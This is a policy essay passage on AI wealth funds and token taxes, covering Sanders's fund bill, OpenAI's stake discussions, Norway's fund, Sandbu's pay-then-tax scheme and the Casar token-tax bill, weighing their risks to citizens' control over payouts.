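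### Public funds and the people who run them

American politicians have shown more interest in a public fund. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock into the fund. It also says the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, which could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69 percent of survey respondents would make AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund.

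The bill gives citizens no personal claim to this money, which goes to the Treasury. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, notes that it could fund direct payments or be used "in such manner as Congress may provide." Congress could therefore redirect the dividend by ordinary law, as Alaska's legislature can. If courts let Congress take half of today's owners' shares as a tax, that precedent might also allow a later Congress to do the same to shares that citizens owned.

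The payout would gradually weaken the public's control over the companies. Large AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty.

Until then, seven commissioners would have extraordinary power. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. They would have to promote goals that can conflict, including worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency, which would give them a lot of discretion. Their independence would depend on whether a president could dismiss them, as Donald Trump has dismissed members of other independent commissions.

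Experience with other state funds justifies some of the worry about managers. American prosecutors say officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from Malaysia's 1MDB fund, whose advisory board the prime minister chaired. Malaysian voters removed his coalition in 2018, and he later went to prison. In the Gulf, state investors already own AI companies such as Saudi Arabia's Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI dividend*. That gives the region's rulers a way to fund payments, but most of their citizens cannot change how the rulers use the shares by voting.

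OpenAI has proposed a milder version, in which the government takes nothing by force. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), whose ideas OpenAI calls "early and exploratory", suggests a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. In a passage Futurism quotes, OpenAI says that returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", but leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to work out how to start the fund.

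By July OpenAI was discussing a donation of 1 to 5 percent of its stock, with no final terms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. A month earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump was interested in a public stake but that no legal mechanism existed. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth $125 for each American, and a yearly payout of 5 percent of that would be about $6. Many other companies would have to donate stock, and grow enormously, before anyone could live on the payouts.

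The donation could still affect how the government treats the company. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. Under Sanders's much larger fund, a safety rule that lowered AI companies' value by 10 percent would cost each American about $100 a year, giving voters as well as officials a reason to oppose it.

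Norway has already faced a version of this conflict, even though its fund owns only small stakes in companies. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government rewrote the rules. The finance minister had warned that the old rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. A fund can therefore give a country shareholder votes in AI companies and also make it reluctant to offend them.

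### Paying people first and taxing them afterwards

Other proposals keep the payment in cash but send it to citizens before the government taxes part of it back. The economist Martin Sandbu proposed in 2006 that governments pay natural resource revenue into an account for each citizen, then tax the accounts to fund public services. Todd Moss, Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz made a similar proposal in *Oil to Cash* (2015), recommending regular payments to everyone that the government taxes like other income. They hope that people who see the full amount will ask what the government does with its share.

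Suppose a government collects $20,000 per citizen from AI companies and needs $8,000 of it for services. Ordinarily, it would keep the $8,000 and send out $12,000. Under Sandbu's plan, it would send out the full $20,000 and collect $8,000 in tax. People keep $12,000 either way. But to cut that to $6,000, the government would only have to reduce a payment in the ordinary arrangement. Under Sandbu's plan, it would have to raise the tax rate from 40 to 70 percent, which a politician would probably find harder to defend.

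The experiments on taxation give this idea some support, but their effects were small, and no country appears to have tried the whole plan. Deducting the tax in advance would be easiest for a treasury but would probably weaken the effect. Even if the plan worked, it would give people more reason to resent a cut but no new way to stop it.

### Taxing AI use

Taxing the profits of AI companies would raise little now. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A token tax would instead tax the use of AI. Tokens are the small units of data that AI models read and produce, and AI companies already bill many customers by the token.

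Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage tax on tokens sold for final use. A 10 percent tax on $20 of tokens would add $2 to the bill. They would exempt AI sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment. If AI companies came to sell mostly to other businesses, the exemption could leave much of their revenue untaxed until a final product reached a customer.

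A bill that Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026 would tax large AI companies directly. They would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Even if all of Anthropic's revenue counted as AI revenue, 3 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion a year, or $6 per American.

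That could start a jobs program, as the sponsors want. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, lists housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care among the work the bill would fund. Such jobs could preserve routine and contact with colleagues better than a payment would. They would preserve less bargaining power, except where other people depended on the work. A strike by child care workers would be a serious problem for parents, but a government would lose little if people stopped doing jobs it had created only to keep them busy.

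This bill and Sanders's will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027, but their sponsors can then reintroduce them.

The tax is also hard to define. Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence contains different numbers of tokens depending on the language and the model, so they want separate rates for different families of models. Leahey (2026) criticizes a Senate bill that prices "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, although the same 10 kilobytes can require very different amounts of computation.

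Irwin and colleagues would have cloud computing companies check the token counts and report the tax to the government. The companies would start with checks from outside the model, fall back on average usage if those failed, and inspect the model's inner workings as a last resort. This could make cheating harder, but everyone's payment would then depend on revenue measured by a handful of companies. A government in a dispute with those companies might struggle to find out how much tax was owed.

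A token tax applies where people use the AI, which is its main attraction for countries without AI companies of their own. Portugal could tax a model that runs in California and use the money to replace some of the lost taxes on wages. But Canada repealed its tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025. If Portugal paid its citizens out of a token tax, a US president whom Portuguese voters can't remove could force the country to cut the payment.
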